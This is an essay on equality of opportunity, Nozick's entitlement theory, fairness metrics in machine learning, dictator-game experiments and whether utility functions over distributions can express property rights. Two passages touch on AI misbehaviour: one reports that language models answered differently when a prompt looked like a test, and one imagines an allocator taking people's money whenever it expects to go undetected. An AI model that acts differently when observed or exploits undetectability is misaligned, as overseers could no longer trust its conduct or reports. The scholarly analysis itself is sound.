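Policy A is best for a utilitarian who cares only about total wages, C is best by maximin, and B is best by Roemer's score. In the lowest third, the worst-off type does better under C than under B, but in the other two thirds it does better under B. Since no policy is best at every rank, Roemer needs a compromise. He usually averages across ranks, but doesn't strongly prefer this to two other methods.

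A list of incomes is not enough to calculate the score. If the six wages under B were the same but the poor type earned the three lowest (12, 20 and 22), the score would fall from 23 to 18, while the average and lowest wages would not change.

The choice of circumstances has even more influence. If the official lists none, everyone belongs to one type, so the score is the average wage and A wins. If the list is so long that everyone is alone in their type, no differences in effort remain, so the score is the lowest wage and C wins. An official can therefore get any of the three policies from the same formula by changing which facts about people count as circumstances.

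In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2024) argues for measuring as many circumstances as possible, because the procedure attributes the effect of any unmeasured circumstance to effort. Five circumstances could divide a population of a million into 128 types of about 8,000 people each, and Swedish records allow more than a thousand types. Roemer also argues that everything people did before an age of consent, perhaps 16, should count as circumstance. In one of his 2002 examples, he held people responsible for how many years they stayed at school, but on his later view someone who left at 15 would not be responsible for leaving.

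The procedure uses less history than luck egalitarianism seems to require. Roemer assumes that greater effort brings better outcomes, so he infers people's effort from how their wages rank within their type. A poor child who grows up to earn 35 by fraud, or wins it in a lottery, counts as having worked hard. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Roemer concedes that his method does not distinguish luck from effort. David Jenkins also objects that effort is not comparable between people in radically unequal circumstances. Roemer replies to such critics that social science aims to get things approximately right. That is a fair defence when the method is used to set a school budget, but not when it is used to decide what a particular person is owed.

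### Equality of opportunity in machine learning

Programs that choose borrowers or job applicants do make decisions about particular people. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) applies Roemer's idea to these programs. A predictive model replaces the policy, features for which people are not accountable replace circumstances, and what people should receive based on their other features replaces effort.

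In one of their examples, years of education count as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice has 5 years and Anna 3, while Ben has 7 and Bob 5. A Rawlsian rule gives Alice the same prospects as Bob. Roemer's rule gives her the same prospects as Ben, since each ranks first for their gender, and it may put her ahead of Bob. But if a woman with 8 years of education then applied, Alice would drop to second even though her own education hadn't changed. One new applicant can shift ranks this much in a pool of four, but would have little effect among 8,000 people with the same circumstances.

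A weaker ideal, *formal equality of opportunity*, requires only that selectors judge everyone by relevant qualifications. Programmers often implement it by deleting race and gender from the data. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, identify two problems: people can use their privileges to gain qualifications before they compete, and winning one contest helps them win the next. Conversely, a borrower with bad credit may get a loan at such high interest that they default, which makes their credit worse. A lender's program that uses only the latest score has no record of this, and even with that record it could not give applicants the schooling they missed.

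Machine-learning researchers use "equal opportunity" in another sense, to mean that groups have equal true positive rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces this metric to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. For example, if 100 men and 50 women would repay a loan, a lender that approves 80 of those men must approve 40 of those women. Heidari and colleagues show that a stricter version, which also equalises approval rates among people who would not repay, matches the Rawlsian rule only if people with the same repayment record are equally accountable for it. That assumption fails if some borrowers default because they have no family to help them through a bad month.

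A lender that refused everyone would also satisfy the metric, since the rate would be zero for both groups. Kuppler and colleagues object that such metrics distribute prediction errors, and that being better qualified for a loan is no reason to deserve fewer errors. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that the metrics test whether departures from a theory of justice's ideal fall unfairly on some groups, not whether the theory is satisfied. This seems the better way to understand them, but it requires someone to specify the ideal.

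*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) instead measures how much rejected applicants would have to change in the future to win approval, and compares the average between groups. It treats a gap as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness, because one group's applicants may be further from approval for reasons relevant to repayment.

None of these methods can determine which features count as circumstance. A person's postcode, for example, could reflect where their parents lived or where the person chose to move. Heidari and colleagues leave the decision to experts and the people affected, and mention Roemer's proposal that societies make it democratically.

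### Harshness and pity

Anderson thinks luck egalitarians treat imprudent people cruelly. She imagines an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. Under Eric Rakowski's strict version of the theory, the driver has no claim of justice to medical care, because he chose the risk. By the same reasoning, injured firefighters must pay for their own treatment, and people who give up wages to care for relatives are left in poverty. Many luck egalitarians would make insurance compulsory to protect people from their own imprudence. Anderson replies that this amounts to telling citizens they are too stupid to run their own lives.

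Brouwer and Kloeg describe three kinds of reply. Some luck egalitarians accept the harsh result, some argue that their theory itself requires public insurance, and others limit how far a person must bear the bad consequences of a choice. Suppose Agnes is hurt while rescuing a neighbour from a fire. She chose the risk, but if people should bear only the consequences they deserve, others should probably pay her medical bills. This last reply brings back the difficulty of judging what people deserve.

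Anderson would instead guarantee certain goods to everyone. The negligent driver would get medical care, but no compensation if his son died in the crash, even if that loss was far worse for him than his own injuries. Her proposal is also easier to administer, because a hospital that treats everyone doesn't have to determine fault. A system with access to driving and medical records might determine fault easily, but Anderson's objection does not depend on how hard that is.

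Anderson also objects to how luck egalitarians treat the people they do help. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends cheques with letters telling the recipients that they are untalented or ugly. Leaving out the letters would not solve the problem, she argues, because the reason for the payment would still express pity. Jonathan Wolff adds that unemployed people would have to prove that they had failed where others found work easily.

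Roemer replies that a policy can correct for circumstances without interrogating each recipient. In his example, both rich and poor people get cancer, but only poor people get tuberculosis. A health ministry can spend more on treating tuberculosis and give every tuberculosis patient the same care, whatever their income or habits. It would need private details from only a small random sample of people to work out how to divide the budget.

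This largely answers the charge of intrusion, at least where a problem mostly affects the disadvantaged type. Anderson's charge of disrespect depends more on which circumstances officials list. Officials can say that poor people are more likely to catch tuberculosis without insulting them, but they would insult a man by telling him that he is entitled to money because nobody wants to marry him.

### Gifts, and how often to equalise

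Nozick would probably raise a different objection, that the rule overrides a giver's decision about who should have more. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have 5 coins each, and Ben gives Ana 2, which leaves them with 7, 3 and 5. Ben is poorer by choice, but Carl now has less than Ana through no fault of his own. A strict luck egalitarian would therefore have Ana and Carl share the gift and end up with 6 each. Ben would still have 3 coins, as he chose, but Carl would get one of the coins Ben meant for Ana.

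Parents' gifts to their children raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026) argues that many of a child's advantages come from the permissible partiality of parents rather than from brute luck. But a child surely has their particular parents by brute luck. Parents' freedom to favour their own children may be a good reason to tolerate the resulting inequality, but it doesn't show that other children have no complaint. Roemer would provide more teaching staff so that loving adults could read to every child, rather than tax parents for reading to their own.

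Equalising only once would interfere with fewer gifts. Anderson notes that Dworkin, Rakowski and Arneson guarantee equality only before people start making adult choices. But storms and illnesses continue after that, and children keep being born, so anyone who wants to correct for brute luck has to keep correcting for it. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (2026) finds that most work on algorithmic fair division ignores what people already have, and proposes equalising the final outcome instead.

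Neither approach would satisfy a luck egalitarian. Suppose a shared computing cluster has 100 new hours to give out each Monday, and Ana has 30 hours left over while Ben has none. Dividing the new hours equally leaves Ana with 80 and Ben with 50, while levelling the totals leaves them with 65 each. A luck egalitarian would want the equal division if Ben used up his hours on a speculative project, but the equal totals if he lost 30 hours to a hardware fault. The program allocating the hours can choose correctly only if it has a log of why Ben's balance fell.

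## How do people and language models divide goods when the histories differ?

Economists have tested whether people would use such a log. They keep the amount of money the same and change the account of where it came from. If people then divide the money differently, they are not following an end-state rule.

### Advantages that people earned

In 1982, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had pairs of people bargain face to face over $14. A random draw made one person in each pair the controller, who would get $12 if the two could not agree. All 12 pairs split the money equally, so every controller took $7, which was $5 less than they could have had without the other person's agreement.

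In *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness* (1985), Hoffman and Spitzer had people compete for the position of controller and told the winners they had earned it. This time only 4 of 22 pairs split equally, and controllers took $12.52 on average. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) report both results in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* and point out a weakness in the second. When an experimenter tells people they have earned a right, they may take it as a hint about how to behave.

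Hoffman and McCabe's team also ran *dictator games*, in which one person divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. People who had earned the dictator's role in a current-affairs quiz gave away less of $10 than people who got it at random. But anonymity had a similar effect. When not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing, although none of them had earned the money. So the quiz winners may have kept more because they expected less blame, not because they thought the money was theirs. That explanation would still suggest a shared norm, because quiz winners would escape blame only if others respected earned advantages.

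In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) combined earned money with anonymity and high stakes. Dictators kept everything 97 per cent of the time, according to Buchanan's *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017). The course notes *Lecture 58 Ultimatum & Dictator Games* separate the effects of earning and anonymity for an experiment of this kind, and earning had a much larger effect. When dictators simply received the money, 17 per cent gave nothing. That rose to 80 per cent when they had earned it by answering questions from a business-school admission test, and to 96 per cent when the experiment was also double-blind.

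### Three ideas of a fair share

In a dictator game, the person dividing the money has a self-interested reason to believe that earned money is theirs to keep. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) tried to separate what people think is fair from how much they care about fairness. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50, to invest in two games. Chance determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. Each student then proposed how to divide the joint income with a partner, knowing how much both had invested and their rates of return.

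Suppose Ana invests 200 kroner at the high rate and makes 800, while Ben invests 100 at the low rate and makes 200. The researchers considered three ideals:

| Ideal | Fair division of the 1,000 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to investment | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian | What each person produced | 800 | 200 |

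The liberal egalitarian treats the rate of return as brute luck and the investment as a choice.

If Ana proposes to keep 800, she may be a libertarian taking exactly what she thinks fair, or an egalitarian taking 300 more than that. Cappelen and colleagues assumed that each student chose the amount y that maximised

V = γy − β(y − m)² / 2X

where X is the joint income, m is the share the student thinks fair, and γ and β are the weights on money and on fairness. The best choice is y = m + γX/β, so people take their fair share plus an extra amount that shrinks as they care more about fairness. A single proposal doesn't reveal m, but proposals in different situations help. For example, when both partners invested the same amount at different rates, only libertarians thought an unequal division fair.

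Students offered their partners 27 per cent of the income on average. The researchers estimated that 43.5 per cent were strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. So more than half thought a fair division depended on what people had done, though many of them took more than they thought fair.

The label "libertarian" fits Nozick's theory loosely, because giving each person what they produced is a patterned principle and his entitlement theory is unpatterned. These students had also joined a game whose rules let a partner divide the income. A strict follower of Nozick could say that they never had an unconditional right to what they produced, and that any division made under the rules was just.

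### Luck and merit in two countries

Asking people to divide other people's money removes most of the self-interest from their choices. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited 1,334 online workers and about 1,000 spectators in each of the United States and Norway. Each spectator saw a pair of workers who had done the same task. One had provisionally received $6 and the other nothing. The spectator could move any whole number of dollars between them, and the workers received the resulting amounts.

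Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others learned that the winner had been more productive. A third group also learned that a lottery had picked the winner, but every dollar they gave to the loser would cost the winner two, so an equal split left each worker with only $2. The table shows the percentage of spectators who chose equal pay.

| Source of the $6 | United States | Norway |
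|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 53.5 | 78.4 |
| Higher productivity | 15.3 | 35.6 |
| Lottery, with costly transfers | 58.1 | 76.0 |

Every case started with the same 6–0 distribution, but its source made a large difference in both countries. Wasting money on transfers made almost no difference.

The utilitarian reason for paying productive workers more, that it encourages effort, can't explain this result, because the workers did not know the pay in advance and the spectators knew this. The workers' expectations don't seem to explain much either. In a follow-up with 1,340 spectators, it made virtually no difference whether the workers had already heard who won the lottery. Rawls could accept this finding, since nobody had promised the winners that they would keep the money.

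From these choices, Almås and colleagues estimated how many people held each view:

| View | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: equal pay whatever the source | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic: unequal pay for productivity but not for luck | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian: the winner keeps everything, even after a lottery | 29.4% | 13.8% |

The meritocratic figures are differences between groups, because each spectator made only one choice. The spectators also knew which worker had produced more, but not how much more or whether the difference came from effort or talent. The experiment therefore can't show whether people side with Nozick or Rawls about unearned talents.

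The experiment also doesn't show that the entitlement theory is popular. On Nozick's theory, if everyone accepts a lottery's rules, the winner has as good a title to the money as someone who worked for it. The largest group in both countries disagreed. They thought history mattered, but in a way closer to desert than to title. A test of entitlement would have to include stolen money, or compare a gift with a theft, and this experiment did neither.

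### Sixty countries

The same researchers and Erik Sørensen ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, published in September 2026 as *Fairness Across the World*. Worldwide, the source of an inequality again mattered much more than the cost of removing it. Countries differed mainly in whether people thought inequality caused by luck was fair.

Norwegians left the least inequality between the workers, and Chinese people left the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing what others had gained by chance. Different understandings of "luck" may partly explain this. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, observes that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning, so people there may not regard the result of a lottery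 as arbitrary.

*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reviews the earlier evidence and compares OECD countries, which are mostly rich, with other countries. People outside the OECD accepted more inequality from luck and less from merit than people in OECD countries did. The history of a holding still affected their choices, but less strongly.

Views also differ within countries. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, found that MBA students at an Ivy League university left substantially more inequality in place than the average American, whether it came from luck or merit. They also responded far more to the cost of redistribution. The people who commission allocation software may well resemble these students more than they resemble the public.

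### A rule designed to win votes

Another way to use people's judgments is to let an AI search for a rule that they will vote for. Koster and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In their game, players start with different numbers of coins and decide how many to put into a public fund. The fund grows, and a redistribution rule determines how much of it each player gets back.

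People first played under three familiar rules. Suppose Ana starts with 10 coins and contributes 6 to a shared fund, while Ben starts with 2 and contributes both. If the fund grows by half, it holds 12 coins to share out.

| Rule | Ana gets back | Ben gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6 | 6 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 9 | 3 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 4.5 | 7.5 |

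Under strict equality, players contributed less as the rounds went on, since they received the same share of the fund whatever they put in.

Koster's team then trained simulated players to behave and vote as the human players had. A second system tested redistribution rules on the simulated players and used reinforcement learning to find the ones that won the most votes. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and under a rival rule, then voted for one of the two. The AI's rule won majorities against the egalitarian and libertarian rules. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it rewarded people for what they gave relative to what they started with, and it paid little to players who kept most of their coins.

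The liberal egalitarian rule needs some history, because it uses a record of each player's starting coins and contributions. But the record does not include how players got their starting coins. If Ana had stolen 8 of her 10 coins from Ben before the first round, she would still get back 4.5. Because the AI was rewarded for votes, it could succeed by favouring a poorer majority over a richer minority, whether or not the minority had a just complaint.

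### What language models do

Most studies of how language models divide money don't test whether the money's origin affects the division. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) tell a model to allocate $100 between itself and another player, without explaining where the $100 came from. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) varies the system prompt, the amount and the unit. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* varies the stake and whether the other player is a human or an AI, and finds that some models offer more than half. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* compares ten models with people. Four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the stake.

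Other researchers compare models' allocations with formal standards of fairness, which concern the final shares. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models' divisions matched human preferences poorly and that models failed to use money to even out unequal shares of other goods. Some models did much better when they could choose from a list of divisions. None of these studies asked a model to divide the $6 from the Norwegian experiment and changed only whether its holder had earned it, won it or stolen it, though this would be easy to do.

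In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) varied how people came to need money. He had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. In one set of appeals, a tenant can't pay the rent because he was laid off, quit his job, or was fired for drinking. Like people, the models gave more when the cause was outside the person's control. The cause mattered roughly ten times as much as the applicant's apparent race or gender. Nobody in these cases had a prior claim to the $10,000, so the results bear on luck egalitarianism more than on entitlement.

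Lukk also found that models behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test. When the appeals differed only in the applicants' names, models overwhelmingly split the money equally. Racial gaps in funding were three to four times larger when the appeals also told different stories, which hid the comparison. A prompt that contrasted an honest worker with a thief would look just as much like a test, so a model's answer to it might be weak evidence of how the model would treat a disputed payment in a long list of accounts.

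Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, come closest to testing judgments about holdings. They gave 42 stories about disputed property to 24 configurations of language models and 108 people recruited in China, and asked them to divide 100 points of ownership among each story's claimants. On average, a model's answers were about as close to a person's as two people's answers were to each other. But the models agreed with one another more than the people did, and divided the points more evenly.

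In one story, someone uncovers a piece of amber but loses it to a wave before picking it up, and another person later finds it and takes it. People typically gave the finder all 100 points. The models fell into two groups: one typically gave the finder 40 and the other 70. In other stories, someone makes an object from another person's material. People gave the maker 43 fewer points for a gold necklace than for a rabbit woven from grass, while models gave 21 fewer.

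The models also gave a later holder about 16 more points in a story where other characters recognized that holder as the owner, whereas human participants gave about 4 fewer. The stories differed in more than one respect, so recognition may not be the whole cause. If it is, a program based on these models would tend to favour a thief whose neighbours all believed he owned the goods. Some of the stories involve sales that the owner never authorized, the closest any of these studies come to stolen holdings, but the main comparisons concern other disputes.

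Spreading the points also makes the answer hard to act on. If a model gives Ana 70 points and Ben 30, the split doesn't show whether an AI agent needs Ben's permission to sell the item.

### Using people's choices as a target

Developers often want an AI system to act as people would want it to. The experiments show that many people give weight to history, so a program given only the workers' $6 and $0 would often make different choices from the people it was supposed to imitate.

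Lukk does not assume that those people are right, and notes serious doubts about whether models should copy the human habit of giving less to people whose own mistakes or addictions caused their need. Philosophers treat moral judgments as evidence, and Nozick relied on his readers' intuitions about Wilt Chamberlain, but philosophers usually mean judgments that survive reflection and criticism. A spectator's quick decision about how to split $6 between strangers is weaker evidence, especially about luck, where people in different countries disagree most.

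Averaging the answers doesn't resolve such disagreements. If half of a group leaves the $6 with the lottery winner and half splits it evenly, the average leaves the winner with $4.50, which nobody chose. Xiao and Wu's models gave a similar in-between answer in a story about a tent that one partner bought and both used. People split into two groups, one giving the buyer about half the points and the other giving the buyer all of them, while the models gave the buyer 70 points. A developer could instead train an allocator on one country's choices, but an allocator trained on Chinese choices would probably let a lottery winner keep more of the prize than one trained on Norwegian choices.

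## Can a utility function over final distributions express entitlement?

A short proof shows that an allocator that sees only the amounts people end up with can't learn to treat a gift differently from a theft, whichever country's choices a developer uses to train it.

Let h₁ be the history in which Ben gives Ana 2 of his 5 coins, and h₂ the history in which she takes them from his coat. Write d(h) for the distribution at the end of history h. A utility function over final distributions scores a history only by how it ends, so

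U(h) = u(d(h))

Both histories end with 7 coins for Ana and 3 for Ben, so d(h₁) = d(h₂), and therefore U(h₁) = U(h₂). But under the entitlement theory, h₁ ends in a just distribution and h₂ in an unjust one, so U cannot express the theory.

The proof holds for any form of u, from a plain sum to a large neural network. It requires only one such pair of histories, and many exist, because an owner could have given away almost anything that a thief can take.

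An allocator that minimizes the gap between Ana's coins and Ben's reverses gifts and thefts alike. A different u might make the allocator leave both alone, but no u can reliably make it reverse only the thefts, because it compares the same two numbers, u(7, 3) and u(5, 5), in both cases. If nine in ten such transfers are gifts, a program that never reverses a transfer will be right nine times in ten, but it will never return stolen coins.

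Many functions are also anonymous, meaning they ignore who holds which share, as time-slice principles do. If Ana has 3 coins and Ben has 7, and Ana steals 4 of his, every Atkinson score is unchanged. An allocator that maximizes such a score has no reason to prevent or reverse the theft.

Nozick thought welfare economics had this fault because economists usually require that relabelling the columns of a distribution make no difference. He imagines a socialist who holds that workers are entitled to what they produce. Suppose the owners of capital get the share he thinks the workers should have, and the workers get the very small share he thinks the owners should have. The socialist would still object, even though the distribution has exactly the shape he wanted.

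### Three repairs

A designer might try giving the function more information. The table shows three kinds of input for the case where Ana and Ben start with 5 coins each.

| Input to the function | After Ben's gift | After Ana's theft |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts with names | Ana 7, Ben 3 | Ana 7, Ben 3 |
| Strength of entitlement, at 1 per coin | Ana 7, Ben 3 | Ana 5, Ben 5 |
| Sequence of distributions | 5–5, then 7–3 | 5–5, then 7–3 |

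If the distribution includes names, the function can at least score Ana having 7 coins differently from Ben having 7. The designer could score the present list of holdings above every other, but an allocator with that function would resist every gift and purchase as well as every theft. Serial numbers on the coins wouldn't help, since Ana could end up with the same two coins by theft or by gift.

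In a footnote, Nozick considers the second input, which replaces the amounts in the table with numbers for the strength of each person's entitlements. These numbers do separate the gift from the theft, but only because whoever supplied them had already looked into the history. Nozick's own objection is that they would not capture entitlements to *particular* things. Suppose Ana owns a violin and Ben owns a bicycle, each worth $300, and their titles are equally strong. If someone swaps the two without their consent, each person still has $300 worth of goods and an entitlement of the same strength. The numbers still match the holdings, even though Ana and Ben each have the other's property.

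The sequence of distributions can be the same whether money was given or stolen, even if balances are recorded every second. The sequence can still be useful evidence, and a bank may well flag an account that somebody empties at three in the morning. But if the owner really did send all the money to a friend at that hour, a function of the balances has to give the gift the same score as a theft that produces the same balances.

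To tell them apart, the function needs information about what Ana and Ben did. A designer could have it score whole histories, including actions, or add a title register to the state. Either way, it would no longer be a function of distributions alone.

### Property as a means to welfare

An allocator that evaluates only end states may still leave Ben's coins alone. David Hume argued that everyone gains from stable rules of property, even though following them can do harm in a particular case, as when an honest man returns a fortune to a miser. Mill based the rules of justice largely on people's need for security, without which they could not count on keeping any other good.

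Suppose Ana is ill, and moving 2 coins from Ben to her would raise total welfare by 3 units. If the neighbours find out, 100 of them will buy locks and work less, and each will lose 0.1 units of welfare, or 10 in total. The expected gain is therefore 3 − 10p, where p is the probability that they find out. A utilitarian allocator takes Ben's coins if p is below 30 per cent and leaves them alone if it is above.

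An allocator that edits balances in a database might be much harder to catch than a burglar. If it could also predict people's reactions accurately, it could choose takings that nobody would react to, such as money from an account whose owner had forgotten it. Even a public taking might do little harm if people were sure it would never happen again. So under this defence, Ben's claim to his coins is weakest against the most capable allocators.

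A good reply is that people who can read the allocator's objective will know it takes coins whenever it expects to go undetected, so they will buy locks even if they never catch it. An allocator that foresaw this might produce more welfare by publicly binding itself to leave holdings alone. But Ben's protection would then depend on how well his neighbours understood the software, which seems an odd basis for his claim to his own coins.

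The law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell suggest that rights can serve as rules for officials who can't be trusted to maximize welfare. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that rights are valuable because they also protect people from officials who do maximize it. If a large majority hated a small minority enough, removing the minority might raise total welfare. On Chang's account, people would therefore need rights even against an allocator that could be trusted completely to maximize welfare, while on Kaplow and Shavell's account they would not.

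The indirect defence also protects security of possession, which is the wrong thing to protect from Nozick's point of view. If Ana's grandmother stole a field from Ben's grandfather, returning it now might alarm everyone whose title is equally old. Concern for security then favours leaving the field with Ana, whereas the entitlement theory favours rectification.

### Two readers and one book

Defenders of end-state rules can reply that coins were the wrong thing to count. Arrow's *Nozick's Entitlement Theory of Justice* explains that welfare economists apply their criteria to people's levels of satisfaction rather than to specific goods. The view that only these levels matter is called *welfarism*. Economists can prove that free exchange has efficient results under certain conditions. Arrow observes that Nozick's criteria are much like this theorem, except that Nozick turns its conclusions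 into axioms.

The proof about the coins also applies to welfare. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, imagined two ways a poor person might gain at a richer person's expense. In one, the government transfers wealth to the poorer person. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Sen stipulated that each person's welfare is the same in both cases, so any function of welfare levels must give both outcomes the same score.

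*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that rights are hard to accommodate even in a ranking that can use every detail of the outcomes. In Sen's example, a prude and a lewd man are the two possible readers of a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude doesn't want to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

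| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Sen takes this to mean that when two outcomes differ only in whether a man reads it, that man's preference settles how society ranks them. The ranking should also satisfy the *weak Pareto principle*, by which an outcome that everyone prefers ranks higher. Three results follow:

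1. The lewd man's right ranks "lewd man reads it" above "nobody reads it".
2. The prude's right ranks "nobody reads it" above "prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer "prude reads it" to "lewd man reads it", so it ranks higher.

The ranking goes in a circle. Numbers cannot do that, so no utility function can satisfy all three conditions.

Sen concluded that society should sometimes disregard a unanimous preference. Nozick rejected the way Sen had set up the problem. In his view, a right lets its holder fix some feature of the world, and society then chooses among the options that remain. The right doesn't give its holder a say in how society ranks two outcomes. If I have a right to live in either New York or Massachusetts and I choose Massachusetts, nobody needs to rank the outcomes in which I live in New York. Similarly, once the prude declines the book and the lewd man reads it, only one outcome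 remains, so society has nothing to rank.

Both men would still have preferred the prude to read the book. Allan Gibbard's solution, which Chang defends, is to let people trade their rights. The prude can promise to read it if the lewd man promises not to. Sen answers that the lewd man may have no way to check that the prude reads it. Chang regards this as a practical obstacle that doesn't show the trade would be undesirable.

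Nozick should welcome such a trade, since it is an ordinary contract. But he would not let an allocator impose the result merely because it calculates that both men prefer it. Preferring an outcome isn't the same as consenting to it, so Ana still needs to ask Ben for 2 of his coins even if he would be glad for her to have them.

### Rights as permitted moves

Economists later developed Nozick's reply into a formal theory. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited*, argue that Sen's definition often conflicts with ordinary ideas about rights. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell the earlier paper's counterexample, in which two people, here called Ana and Ben, each choose between a white shirt and a blue one. Ana wants their shirts to match, and Ben wants them to differ.

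| Outcome | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both white | 1st | 3rd |
| Both blue | 2nd | 4th |
| Ana white, Ben blue | 3rd | 1st |
| Ana blue, Ben white | 4th | 2nd |

Neither knows what the other wants, so each avoids the shirt that could lead to the outcome they like least, and both wear white. But Ben would have preferred to wear blue while Ana wore white, an outcome that differs only in the colour of his own shirt. By Sen's definition, his right has not been respected, although he chose his shirt freely.

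If they had both hoped for the best instead, Ana would have worn white and Ben blue. The outcome would have been different even though their preferences and options were the same. So even a rule that takes everyone's preferences into account can't predict what will happen when people are free to choose their own shirts.

The alternative is to represent rights by a *game form*, which specifies what each person can do and what outcome each combination of actions produces. It also classifies each action as permissible or impermissible, without mentioning anyone's preferences. In a game form for the coins, Ben may keep his coins or offer some, and Ana may accept or refuse. Ana can also take coins from his coat, but that is impermissible. The gift and the theft both lead to 7–3, but only the theft includes an impermissible action.

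A game form can therefore express the distinction that a function of the distribution misses, because it classifies actions instead of scoring results. A designer who adopted one would have to give an AI rules about what it may do, as well as a goal.

Pattanaik and Xu point out that some rights also depend on motives. An employer may be permitted to dismiss a worker, but not because the worker is Muslim. A list of permitted actions that omits reasons will either forbid some legitimate dismissals or allow some discriminatory ones.

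Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, identify conditions under which rights represented as game forms still conflict with the Pareto principle. Anyone who accepts the resulting inefficiency needs a reason to value the procedure itself. Suzumura (1999), in *Consequences, opportunities, and procedures*, argues that economists should give procedures weight of their own, and gives the example of dividing a cake. Two children might get equal halves because a parent cut the cake, or because one child cut it and the other chose, but the children have a say only in the second case.

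### When everyone prefers the less just world

A designer who still wants a utility function could let it depend on a complete description of the world, including whether anyone has stolen anything. The proof about the coins doesn't apply to such a function, but a theorem in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) does. It covers any social welfare function that depends on something besides people's utilities. If the function is also continuous in at least one good, so that tiny changes in the amount of that good never make the score jump, it must sometimes rank a world above one that everyone strictly prefers to it.

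To see why, suppose a function gives one point per coin and subtracts one if there has been a theft, and that Ana and Ben care only about how many coins they have. The world with the gift scores 10 and the world with the theft scores 9, though each person is as well off in one as in the other. If each person had a hundredth of a coin more in the world with the theft, both would prefer it to the world with the gift, but it would score only 9.02.

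The general argument is the same. A non-welfarist function must give different scores to some pair of worlds in which each person's utility is the same in both. Because the function is continuous, a small enough improvement for everyone in the lower-scoring world will leave its score below the other's.

Kaplow and Shavell conclude that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must give fairness no weight except as it affects people's utility. But fairness and the Pareto principle conflict only when people have unusual preferences. Most victims mind being robbed, and a hundredth of a coin wouldn't make up for it. Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness as part of a person's utility, so, as Chang observes, no conflict can arise if even one person always prefers the fairer outcome.

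Chang also proposes that principles of fairness should give way whenever everyone prefers a less fair outcome. In the example, the function would then have to rank the improved world with the theft above the world with the gift. But if Ben had a hundredth of a coin *less* in the world with the theft than in the world with the gift, the function could again penalize the theft. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a difference of pennies could change the whole basis of a decision. Chang answers that the pennies determine whether anyone is worse off and could complain. This answer is reasonable, but it requires giving up continuity. The social welfare functions Chang builds on this idea still rank all the alternatives without cycles.

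Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) object in a comment that welfarism, as social choice theorists define it, requires one formula for every possible set of preferences, not just those of a single society. The theorem establishes welfarism in this sense only with further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree in their reply but call the point irrelevant, because the principles they criticize already use facts other than utility within a single society. They are right about the entitlement theory, whose verdict depends on whether Ana stole the coins even if Ana and Ben are the only people who will ever live.

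A follower of Nozick can say that side constraints don't score worlds, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. If Ben agrees to give up 2 coins in return for something he values more, Ana's taking them isn't theft. But suppose Ben is at sea and unreachable. Ana would gladly give him 3 coins next week for 2 today, and an allocator is certain, correctly, that he would gladly accept. A constraint that requires Ben's actual consent still forbids the exchange. A designer who finds this too strict could let the allocator act on consent it predicts, but would then have to decide how sure the allocator must be and what it owes Ben if he returns and objects.

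## Can a utility function over whole histories express it, and at what cost?

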